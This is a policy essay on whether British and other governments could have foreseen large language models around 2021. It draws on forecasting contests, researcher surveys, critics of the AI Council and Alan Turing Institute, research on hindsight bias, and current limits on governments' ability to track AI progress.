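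The Council listed seven things a national capability should do, starting with rigorous testing of what the models could and couldn't do. In an annex, it proposed an AI "proving ground" based on NACA, the American aeronautics committee founded in 1915. By the Second World War, NACA was using wind tunnels and test pilots to examine each new aircraft before deployment, but it left companies to build them. A proving ground would have been cheaper than competing with OpenAI, and useful even if every leading model remained foreign. Clark had been requesting something similar since 2018.

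By then the government had already announced a taskforce, and on 24 April it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million (UK Government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*). Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines, and it reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. This solved the problem that had slowed the strategy, because a body with its own money and the prime minister's support doesn't need every department to agree first.

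At that point, monitoring was only a small part of the plan. The money was to fund infrastructure and let public services buy and try the models, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities and to lead on the safety and reliability of foundation models.

The emphasis soon moved towards safety. In September 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) listed Ian Hogarth as chair of the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce. The AI Safety Institute succeeded the taskforce, with £400 million of government funding to the end of the decade, according to UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024). According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the institute, since renamed the AI Security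 Institute, "helps the Government assess and identify potential emerging risks", which is very similar to what officials had promised in September 2021.

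## What forecasters, researchers and companies expected, 2021 to 2022

Officials deserve blame for failing to foresee something in 2021 only if other people did better with the same evidence. Several groups wrote down what they expected at the time, some with money at stake, so we can compare officials with them fairly directly.

### The forecasting contest of August 2021

In August 2021, the month the Stanford report on foundation models came out, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt held a contest to predict how fast AI would improve. He ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four standard tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probabilities for a range of possible scores, as well as a single best guess.

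Two of the tests were for language models. The best score was then 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and about 44% on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test that DeepMind later used for Gopher.

| Test | Task | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the crowd's 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Answer school, university and professional exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
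| Something Something v2 | Recognise what is happening in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognise pictures that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A 90% range is one that should contain the result nine times out of ten. If the crowd had judged its ranges well and the four results were independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been

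$$1-0.9^4-4(0.1)(0.9^3)\approx 0.05$$

The results on MATH and MMLU weren't really independent, since one advance in language models could raise both. But both scores were far out in the tail of the crowd's distribution, and the gain on MATH was more than seven times what the crowd expected. The crowd did reasonably well on the two vision tests, slightly overestimating progress on one of them.

The miss on MATH was partly bad luck. Google published Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little optimistic. Luck doesn't explain the errors in the longer forecasts. The crowd had expected 52% by June 2025, and Minerva almost reached that three years early. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the result of a question by Barnett (2021) on the forecasting site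 Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. On MMLU, DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022, which Hoffmann and colleagues noted was above the crowd's forecast for June 2023.

Steinhardt himself had thought the crowd too optimistic about MATH. His group had created the test, and someone had told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The group had found that scores rose only slowly as models grew, which suggested that progress would need better methods as well as larger models. Minerva used better methods, including extra training on mathematical text and prompts that made it work step by step. So an official who had extrapolated from model size alone would also have got MATH badly wrong.

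### Could a government have bought a better forecast?

The contest had weaknesses that might explain the errors. The prize money came to about $80 per contestant for each test, or $20 for each yearly question. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Forecasters of this kind usually predict politics and wars, so they may have known little about AI.

Steinhardt checked this by paying about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The team could enter any range it liked. It gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the 50.3% Minerva reached in 2022.

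It is hard to think of a better team for a government to have hired than Samotsvety, which had won the first season of Foretell, a forecasting platform built for policymakers. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, started Foretell in 2020 to collect forecasts on technology and security. Sempere (2021), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, reports that his team finished well ahead of every other and that he came fifth of 646 people. CSET also found that Foretell's crowd beat projections from historical data. Sempere's teammate Eli Lifland entered the Hypermind contest too. He reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* that he came 70th of 146, slightly above average, although he and the crowd both missed badly on two questions.

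The British government launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later The Economist reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made forecasts on it. The platform is closed to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked about language models.

Platforms like these help only if someone asks the right question. Steinhardt's contest shows that someone could ask a precise question about language models in 2021, but a specialist had to choose the tests, and a minister would have needed someone to explain why competition mathematics mattered. A question about the policy forecast would have been easier to explain. For example, Foretell or Cosmic Bazaar could have asked what share of the AI products that governments bought in 2025 would run on models from the three largest suppliers.

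Officials would also have struggled to know whether to adjust the forecasts up or down. In July 2021 a check of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. An official who applied that finding to the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest a month later would have lowered them, when they were already too low. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, cites the check in a later review of the 111 AI questions it commissioned from Metaculus in 2019.

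Forecasters improved once they had some results to learn from. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviewed predictions for June 2023 that he and others had made the previous summer. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Its median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that just combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla would already have given 74.2% when the forecast was made.

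Steinhardt also examined a four-month forecasting tournament from 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and 89 experts took part, and the organisers rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for accuracy. At first the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, because they hadn't noticed that Minerva had already scored 50.3%. The AI experts gave higher forecasts. Steinhardt couldn't yet score either group's 2024 forecasts, but he compared them with newer ones from Metaculus and judged that the experts had done better.

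A government could easily have avoided the superforecasters' mistake without any theory of intelligence by employing someone to read new papers and track the record on the MATH benchmark.

### What researchers said in surveys

Most governments would have asked AI researchers before they asked forecasters. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted in the spring of 2016, 352 replied. They estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They gave it a 50% chance of being able to translate languages by 2024, write a high-school essay by 2026 and write a bestselling book by 2049.

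These forecasts were reasonable for people who had not yet seen a transformer. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay at the end of 2022, about three years earlier than the researchers had predicted. But their answers depended heavily on the wording, so a ministry could have drawn quite different conclusions from the same survey. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when asked when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same question, they said 122 years.

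Three years later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 2,652 authors similar questions and analysed forecasts from 296, publishing the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Most answered in September and October 2019, seven or eight months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Respondents gave a 50% chance of an AI-written New York Times bestseller by 2034. The 2016 answers, reanalysed by a newer method, gave 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers may be the reason for the earlier date. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys moved closer, even though the later survey asked when somebody would actually do each task and the earlier one asked only when it would be feasible.

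These changes suggest that researchers had noticed the progress in language, but the evidence is weak because only about 37 people forecast each task and most of the individual changes could be due to chance. The researchers' forecast date for human-level AI barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although that change could also be due to chance. An official who looked only at the overall date for human-level AI would have concluded that little had changed since 2016.

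The 2019 survey also had no question about whether one model might do several of the tasks it covered, a gap that matters more for the policy forecast. It covered translation, essays, phone banking, Python code and a bestselling novel in separate questions, as if each would need its own system. National strategies divided AI by sector and the researchers' surveys divided it by task, so a foundation model did not fit naturally into either.

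By 2022 the evidence was much stronger, but specialists in language software were still divided. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. The survey ran in May and June of that year, two years after GPT-3 appeared and half a year before ChatGPT. The analysis covered 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Each person said whether they agreed with each statement in a list, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

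One statement in the survey was that existing methods, scaled up with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed on average that 47% would agree, but 17% did, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. An official who asked a language researcher in 2022 what the field thought about scale would therefore probably have heard that opinion was evenly split, when a large majority disagreed with the statement.

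The 17% does not measure how many accepted the technical forecast, because somebody could reject such an extreme statement and still expect GPT-3's successors to write excellent letters. Other answers suggest that many expected large changes, with 57% agreeing that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. But half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning, which the leading language models did not use. And 30% expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half within ten years.

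Respondents' views also differed by region. In the United States, 61% thought that a model trained only on text could in some real sense understand language, given enough data and computing power, compared with 31% in Europe. The sample was small and leaned towards Twitter users, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a European ministry consulting its own universities would have heard more doubt than an American one.

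The researchers agreed much more about the concentration of power in a few firms. Michael and colleagues found that 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited work of the next decade, and 74% thought private firms already had too much influence over the field. This part of the policy forecast was the majority view among specialists before ChatGPT. A government could have learned this from them without deciding whether language models understood anything.

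### Daniel Kokotajlo's story about 2026

A few individuals made forecasts that were more accurate than any crowd's. The best-known example is "What 2026 looks like", which Daniel Kokotajlo posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, when he worked for a small research group on long-term risks. He wrote it as a history of the next five years and tried to make each year the most likely continuation of the one before.

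For 2022 he predicted that companies would have fine-tuned large models to answer questions and hold conversations. People would enjoy talking to these chatbots and be willing to pay for them, but would find them erratic, and intellectuals would dismiss them as shallow. For 2023 he predicted enormous hype, bitter articles about whether the models really had common sense, and excitement about AI assistants. This describes the year after ChatGPT's release very well. It is also the closest thing to an adoption forecast published in 2021, although he did not suggest that one product would reach 100 million people in two months.

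He also got a good deal wrong. He expected AI to match experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about the level of the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. He expected AI assistants to arrive in earnest in 2026, several years later than they did. He thought AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate political territories, a much more extreme outcome than what happened.

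An official probably could not have picked him out in advance. He had no public record of scored forecasts on language models, no senior post and no experiment to point to. The same forum carried the draft essay predicting that larger language models would disappoint. If enough people publish detailed stories about the future, one will turn out to be accurate by luck, and readers at the time could not have told from the story alone whether its writer had skill.

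An official who chose an adviser in the usual ways would have gone elsewhere. One who wanted credentials would have gone to the researchers in the surveys, one who wanted a track record to the forecasting group Samotsvety, and one who wanted inside knowledge to OpenAI, which had products to sell.

Kokotajlo's later record makes it less likely that his earlier forecast was accurate by luck, but nobody had that evidence in 2021. After working at OpenAI, he published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, with several co-authors in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that, on the things they could measure, AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but these were specific enough for others to check.

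A government could have collected several scenarios like Kokotajlo's, including pessimistic ones, and asked what it would regret not having done if each came true. It could have done this without knowing which forecaster was right.

### The surprise at ChatGPT

Even the people who built ChatGPT did not expect it to be a hit. Several of them told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that they had thought of the release as a modest research preview. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on ChatGPT, had expected it to gain a following but nothing like the mainstream popularity it had. The Atlantic later reported that employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users after five days.

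The technology surprised them much less. OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models through its API for months, and Schulman said ChatGPT's abilities on standard tests were not very different from theirs. OpenAI had made the model easier to talk to and put it on a free web page. Although the company had been right about language models since 2019, it underestimated by at least a factor of ten how many people would want to use ChatGPT that week.

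Rival companies do not seem to have foreseen ChatGPT's success either. Google demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not release it to most of the public. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Anthropic finished training an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because people were mocking its false answers.

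A company's decision to hold a product back is weak evidence of what it expected. Google worried that a chatbot's wrong answers would damage its reputation, and Anthropic worried about safety, so either might have waited even if it had foreseen the demand. But Google's alarm in December suggests that its managers had not foreseen how quickly a rival's chatbot would become so popular, even though the company had the technology, the users and more data about what people search for than any government.

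Nobody can reasonably blame a ministry for missing something that OpenAI's own staff missed a few days before it happened.

### Todd's review of later forecasts

Forecasters have had much more evidence since ChatGPT, but most have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

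Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

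These errors are less independent than they look in a long list. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that he didn't know in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on almost every test. Most people did correctly expect no large effect on national income or employment by now.

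Todd's review makes the forecasters of 2021 look less careless. If people who had used ChatGPT for two years still misjudged what would come next, small prizes and unfamiliarity with language models probably don't fully explain the low forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The review also makes it harder to argue that governments were unusually blind, since a ministry that had followed the subject closely would most likely have underestimated progress too.

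Todd judges that someone would have done well to take what company leaders predicted for the next six months and expect it within six to 18 months. In 2019 it was sensible to discount OpenAI's predictions about larger models somewhat, because the company gained from being believed. But an official who ignored them altogether lost what turned out to be one of the better sources.

Forecasters can also correct for repeated errors in one direction. In August 2021 nobody had the track record needed to do this, and the check of Metaculus questions suggested a correction in the wrong direction. After 30 June 2022 there was at least one clear public warning, and Steinhardt's own forecasts improved within weeks of it.

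The forecasts made in 2021 were high enough to act on. Hypermind forecasters expected the share of competition mathematics problems that AI could solve to rise from 7% to 52% within four years. Progress was much faster than that, but anyone drafting a ten-year strategy who believed the forecast in August 2021 would still have had good reason to include language models.

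## The charge of failure and the problem of hindsight, 2023 to 2026

The best-documented accusations that officials and their advisers had missed language models come from Britain. From 2023, critics there named particular bodies, mainly the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, and most of those bodies responded.

### What the critics said

Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called the Alan Turing Institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK" (*How not to build an AI Institute*, on Alec Muffett's blog, 2025). His complaint was more about research than foresight, and an institute that does no important work on language models can still warn ministers about them.

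In June 2023, Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) through Blair's institute. They wrote that the government's advisory bodies had picked up neither transformers nor large language models "until ChatGPT was headline news". As evidence they cited the latest AI strategies of the government, the Turing and the University of Cambridge, which made little or no mention of such models. They wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council, wind down the Turing's AI work and fund a new national laboratory.

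Their explanation was that neural networks, the family of methods that includes transformers, were out of favour until about 2012, particularly in Britain, so many senior British experts had built their careers on other methods. The essay on Muffett's blog adds that computer science courses at leading British universities hardly covered neural networks even in 2018 to 2020. If this is right, a ministry could have consulted many professors and still heard little about language models.

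Documents from the time support only part of the charge. The 2021 strategy left out language models, but the government's July 2022 paper on regulating AI discussed them, so the charge is too strong for the government as a whole. It fits the AI Council better, because the Council's memo on language models is dated December 2022.

Blair and Hague also wrote that nobody can make precise predictions about AI's progress, which is hard to reconcile with blaming advisers for not anticipating it. The two positions are compatible only if the complaint is that advisers missed something that already existed, which is a more modest charge and easier to prove.

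The 2025 essay on Muffett's blog has the most detail on the Turing. At the institute's main conference in 2023, the only talk on generative AI was by Gary Marcus, the critic of GPT-3. The institute's new strategy that year mentioned large language models once in 66 pages. The essay also relies on interviews with unnamed former staff, who were describing in 2025 what colleagues had believed years before.

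The essay claims that the Turing's output did not mention language models at all until early 2023. This may be literally true of its publications, but it gives the wrong impression, because the institute already had its foundation-model programme by then and held a conference on language models in February 2023. According to BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023*, one speaker there presented a Stanford project that was testing 34 models in 42 situations.

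The government itself had even less expertise. Ian Hogarth, who took over the Foundation Model Taskforce in mid-2023, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had found one person in the technology department with a background in machine learning, who had left a PhD to advise the secretary of state.

The Turing's critics have since added other complaints. In UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025), a co-author of a think-tank report says the institute "has failed to deliver", and an UnHerd article mentions a failure to prepare the government for major technological developments. UKRI, the national research funder, later reviewed the institute. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but asks for clearer focus, stronger governance and better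 value for money. Most of these criticisms have little bearing on language models, because an institute can be badly run without having missed anything foreseeable.

### How the advisers answered

Michael Wooldridge, the Alan Turing Institute's director of foundational AI research, said in 2023 that "hindsight is a wonderful thing." Senior researchers at the institute argued that it was unfair to single them out because language models had surprised the whole world.

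The essay on Muffett's blog has a good answer to the problem of hindsight. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey by the investors Nathan Benaich and Hogarth himself, covered language models in 2019, and national newspapers reported OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Jean Innes, the Turing's incoming chief executive, conceded much the same when she told the Communications and Digital Committee that the models had been "current in the research community for some time". The surprise was ChatGPT's popularity, but a national AI institute needed to know only that the technology existed and was improving.

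The Turing's origins give it a better excuse. The government announced it in 2014 as a data science institute, with £42 million over five years, and added AI to its work only in 2017. University academics who became fellows often spent no more than a couple of days a week there. It is hard to see whose job it would have been to tell ministers about a new kind of model, which excuses the researchers more than the ministers who had designed the institute.

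In November 2023 the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, about suggestions that the AI Council had failed to alert the government. He rejected them, and said that ministers had closed the Council because its members' terms had ended and its quarterly meetings were too slow. The chair also recalled that Wendy Hall, a former member, had pointed to a letter the Council sent to a minister in 2022. This was probably the December memo, in which case it was sent just after ChatGPT's release and doesn't show that the Council foresaw anything.

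Neil Lawrence, another former member, may have been earlier. He told the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that he had first tried to give advice on the subject "way back" in September, presumably meaning September 2022. Language models don't appear in the minutes of the Council's meeting that month, but he could have given the advice elsewhere.

Hall defended the 2021 strategy on different grounds. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that the strategy's plans for skills and adoption were still relevant. She also said that by concentrating on the safety of the newest models, the government was neglecting other kinds of AI such as face recognition, which it had still not regulated. She may well have been right, and a strategy can be good policy even if it misses an important technology.

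### Fischhoff's experiments

Wooldridge's remark refers to a real effect. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, without saying how it ended. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, a different outcome for each group. They then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the rest of the account.

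| Outcome | Average estimate when told nothing | Average estimate when told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each outcome looked 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to the students who believed it had happened. Three of the four groups had been told a false outcome, so they can't have been responding to clues in the account about what really happened. Students also gave more weight to the facts that fitted the outcome they had been given.

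Fischhoff then told new groups the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other students who didn't know it would have. Their estimates still leaned towards the outcome they had been told. A critic in 2023 who asks what officials should have expected in 2021 is attempting the same task.

In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published an experiment even closer to the case of governments. Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others were told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent. More than half said it had, though it had made the same choice as most of the first group.

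### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

Later researchers combined many such studies. In 1991 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham analysed 122 of them and found a small average effect, which was smaller still for people who knew the subject well. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues analysed 95 and measured the effect as

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{after}}-\bar{x}_{\text{before}}}{s}\approx 0.39$$

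where the two averages are the estimates of people who know the outcome and people who don't, and $s$ is the usual spread between individuals. With a $d$ of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't. So hindsight can easily turn "possible" into "likely". It is not normally strong enough to make a wild guess look like a certainty.

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, as Fischhoff found in 1977. Having them explain how things might have gone differently helps more. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave nearly 200 neuropsychologists a case with several possible diagnoses. Those who had to write down a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't. But when Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people for ten ways the Gurkha war could have ended otherwise, the bias grew, apparently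 because people found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that the real ending had been inevitable.

For language models, two alternatives are probably enough. Developers might have run short of good text, since the 2020 scaling-law paper predicted that its trends would break down at some point. Or the models might have kept producing false information so often that few people outside marketing and programming found them worth paying for. Both were sensible expectations in September 2021, and someone who held either could have written a strategy much like Britain's.

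### Pearl Harbor and the noise

Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook the irrelevant information that obscured a warning at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter showed this in her 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships were in each. American intelligence translated the message two months before the attack.

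To a reader today this looks like a plan for a bombing raid. At the time, Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships in other ports, and there was much better evidence of an attack in South-East Asia, an attack that did come. Officers in Hawaii expected sabotage. The army there had gone on full alert in June 1940, and nothing had happened. Wohlstetter called the useful messages signals and everything else noise. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote.

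A list of only GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 leaves out the noise that surrounded them. Officials in 2021, if they heard of them at all, heard of them among reports on vaccines, broadband, semiconductors and dozens of other AI systems. GPT-2 also resembled the 1940 alert, because OpenAI warned that it might be dangerous, released it nine months later, and not much happened.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that better collection of intelligence would not solve this problem. He found that in the best-known failures, someone had usually collected the important facts, and the leaders who received them made the most serious mistakes. He also argued that a more sensitive warning system would miss less but raise more false alarms, and leaders would learn to ignore it. His argument fits the American case well, since the security commission cited the GPT-3 paper without changing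 its view of machine learning.

The comparison with Pearl Harbor has limits. Japan hid its plans, whereas OpenAI announced its models on its website and wanted attention. Commanders had too few ships and aircraft to guard every target, but a government can mention several technologies in a few pages of a strategy document. Officials also had years to ask someone what the signals meant, rather than weeks.

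### What else looked promising in 2021

Much of the noise came from technologies that governments were already backing. British governments chose seven different sets of priority technologies between 2012 and 2023, according to the essay on Muffett's blog. Four of the most popular choices worldwide were blockchain (a shared record that no single owner controls), quantum computing (which uses the physics of very small things to speed up certain calculations), driverless cars, and digital twins (detailed computer models of real objects, such as bridges, updated with sensor data).

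| Technology | Official backing by 2021 | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | German strategy of 2019, Australian roadmap of 2020 | Cryptocurrencies worth over $1 trillion | Most public records already have an owner whom people trust |
| Quantum computing | British national programme since 2014 | In 2019 a Google machine did a calculation that would have taken ordinary computers far longer | The calculation had no practical use |
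| Driverless cars | British aim, set in 2017, of having them on the road by 2021 | A taxi service without drivers near Phoenix, Arizona | Companies kept missing their own deadlines |
| Digital twins | British national programme since 2018 | Engineers already used them for engines and buildings | No common measure of whether they were improving |
| Large language models | A few publicly backed models | Scaling laws, and hundreds of products using GPT-3 | Unreliable output, and experts who disagreed about it |

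A careful drafter could have separated language models from some of these technologies. Few of the others had a published formula that had predicted the next system's performance. GPT-3 also had customers who paid for it without a subsidy. An official with access could have spent an afternoon giving it letters to summarise, whereas nobody can test a quantum computer's future usefulness that quickly.

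Driverless cars are a difficult case for the charge of failure. They too used neural networks, improved with data and attracted billions from rich companies, yet by 2021 their supporters had been wrong for years. An official who had believed them had good reason to discount the next promise from an AI company. The most useful difference was probably that a driving mistake can kill someone, whereas a bad paragraph only wastes a minute, so language models could spread while they were still unreliable. A drafter could have worked this out in 2021, but it may seem obvious now only because of hindsight.

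A calculation with invented numbers shows how far such evidence could have taken an official. Suppose that 1 in 20 promising technologies becomes very important within a few years. Suppose also that 80% of those show the kind of evidence GPT-3 had, along with 20% of the others. The probability that a technology with this evidence becomes very important is

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.2}\approx 0.17$$

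The evidence more than triples the probability of success, but the technology will still probably disappoint. An official who made this calculation should have paid attention to language models without committing the budget to them.

The losers are also easier to name now. In November 2022 Australia's stock exchange abandoned a plan to rebuild its settlement system on blockchain and wrote off about A$250 million. Picking winners was still hard, though. Seven months later, Blair and Hague suggested that the Alan Turing Institute should concentrate on digital twins.

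### Where the defence from hindsight stops

People overrate an event's probability in hindsight, but that doesn't show the event was improbable. For example, students who didn't know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended thought a British victory was the most likely outcome, and the British did win. Possible hindsight bias is therefore a reason to check a criticism but doesn't refute it.

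Checking for hindsight is possible because documents, unlike memories, don't change when the outcome becomes known. In another 1975 study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. Most remembered being more confident than they had been about events they believed had happened. This is a reason to trust the 2019 *State of AI Report* over what a former Turing employee recalled in 2025 and what a former adviser recalls having said. A critic can still bias the selection by collecting only the few documents that turned out to matter, so it is important to look at what else their readers were reading.

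### A test for blame

Three questions help to separate a blameworthy failure from ordinary bad luck:

1. Did officials have the evidence in their hands?
2. Did comparable observers do better with it?
3. Was a cheap precaution available?

"In their hands" should mean more than public, since no ministry can read all of the thousands of public AI papers. A submission to the ministry counts, and so does a paper that an official document cites in its notes. The European Commission had a letter about GPT-3 in August 2021, and the American commission cited the GPT-3 paper, but German officials had nothing comparable in 2018.

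Comparable observers are people with a similar job and similar information, not whoever turned out to be right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this point in *On being wrong about AI* about Ray Kurzweil, who was one of the few to foresee the rise of neural networks but made so many other confident and oddly precise predictions that Aaronson saw no sound method behind them. Paid forecasters underestimated language models in 2021, and Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* concludes that progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. These comparisons excuse an official who failed to predict how fast the models would improve, but not one who had never heard of them, since two investors had managed to follow the subject from 2019.

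The question about precautions matters most, because it depends least on the probability that hindsight distorts. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm:

$$B<P\times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ its size. Suppose that being unprepared for language models would cost a government £20 million in rushed contracts and wasted work, and that the probability judged without hindsight is the 17% from the earlier calculation. Someone looking back might put it at 35%, if hindsight added about as much as it did for Fischhoff's students.

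| Precaution | Cost | Worth it if the probability is above | At 17% | At 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small team that tests new models | £1 million | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| A larger programme | £6 million | 30% | No | Yes |

The small team is worth having on either estimate, so a critic who blames a government for not having one is probably not misled by hindsight. Only someone looking back would blame it for not having the larger programme. The figure for the harm is invented, and a different one would move both thresholds, but it would still be true that the cheaper the precaution a government neglected, the weaker its defence that critics are judging it with hindsight.

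Hogarth's experience suggests that a government could assemble a team quickly. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that in 11 weeks he had recruited ten people with experience of the most advanced models, although some could have earned ten times as much in industry. He had the prime minister's support and £100 million, which no official had in 2021. But the monitoring Whittlestone and Clark proposed that year needed less expertise than his taskforce did.

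A fair critic would also apply the test to false alarms. Anyone who blames a government for having no one monitoring language models should not also blame it for having had two people monitoring blockchain, even though the money spent on that work now looks wasted.

### Whether governments can track AI now

Governments have more evidence than they did in 2021, but they still lack good warning signs for the most serious risks. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, explained why to the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023. She could describe each step from one case of swine flu to a pandemic, so officials know what to watch for, but nobody could yet describe the steps from current AI to a catastrophe. She also complained that the field had no tradition of making experiments repeatable. She thought officials were better at measuring misinformation,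 but not at measuring the models' accuracy.

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, is more pessimistic. The American state could see where the internet was heading because it had designed the foundations, whereas companies built large language models. Nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from industry. Kim argues that governments can no longer see where AI is going and that companies don't fully know either, because they build larger models and then find out what these can do. She therefore wants governments to set conditions for using AI in public services, employment and credit, much as they regulated genetically modified crops in the 1990s without trying to match biotechnology companies' research.

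Her description captures how unpredictable particular abilities are, but it leaves out how much a government can learn by testing a model once it exists.

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) instead argues that governments could still track the most advanced AI chips, because a handful of factories make virtually all of them and most of their total computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development.

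A count of chips becomes a worse guide each year to what their owners can do with them. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 27 to 216,000. A government could know exactly how many chips a company owned and still be very wrong about what its next model could do. Smuggling makes even the count uncertain, and once a model exists, a few chips are enough to run it.

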